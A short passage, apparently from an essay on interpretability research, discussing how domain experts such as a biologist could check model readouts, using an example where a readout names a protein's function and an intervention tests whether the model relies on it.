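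Domain experts would be most useful where machine learning researchers can't judge the content. So far, the experts in this work have mainly had other roles. Dehaene and Naccache assessed how well the findings match theories of the brain and proposed further experiments, but didn't use the readouts to check a model's answers about neuroscience. One of Anthropic's examples offers a better opportunity. The model reads the raw letters of a protein sequence, and the readout names the protein's biological function. A biologist could tell whether the function is right without knowing anything about neural networks. To find out whether the model relies on it, she would still need someone to replace the word for that function with another and see if the answer changes.
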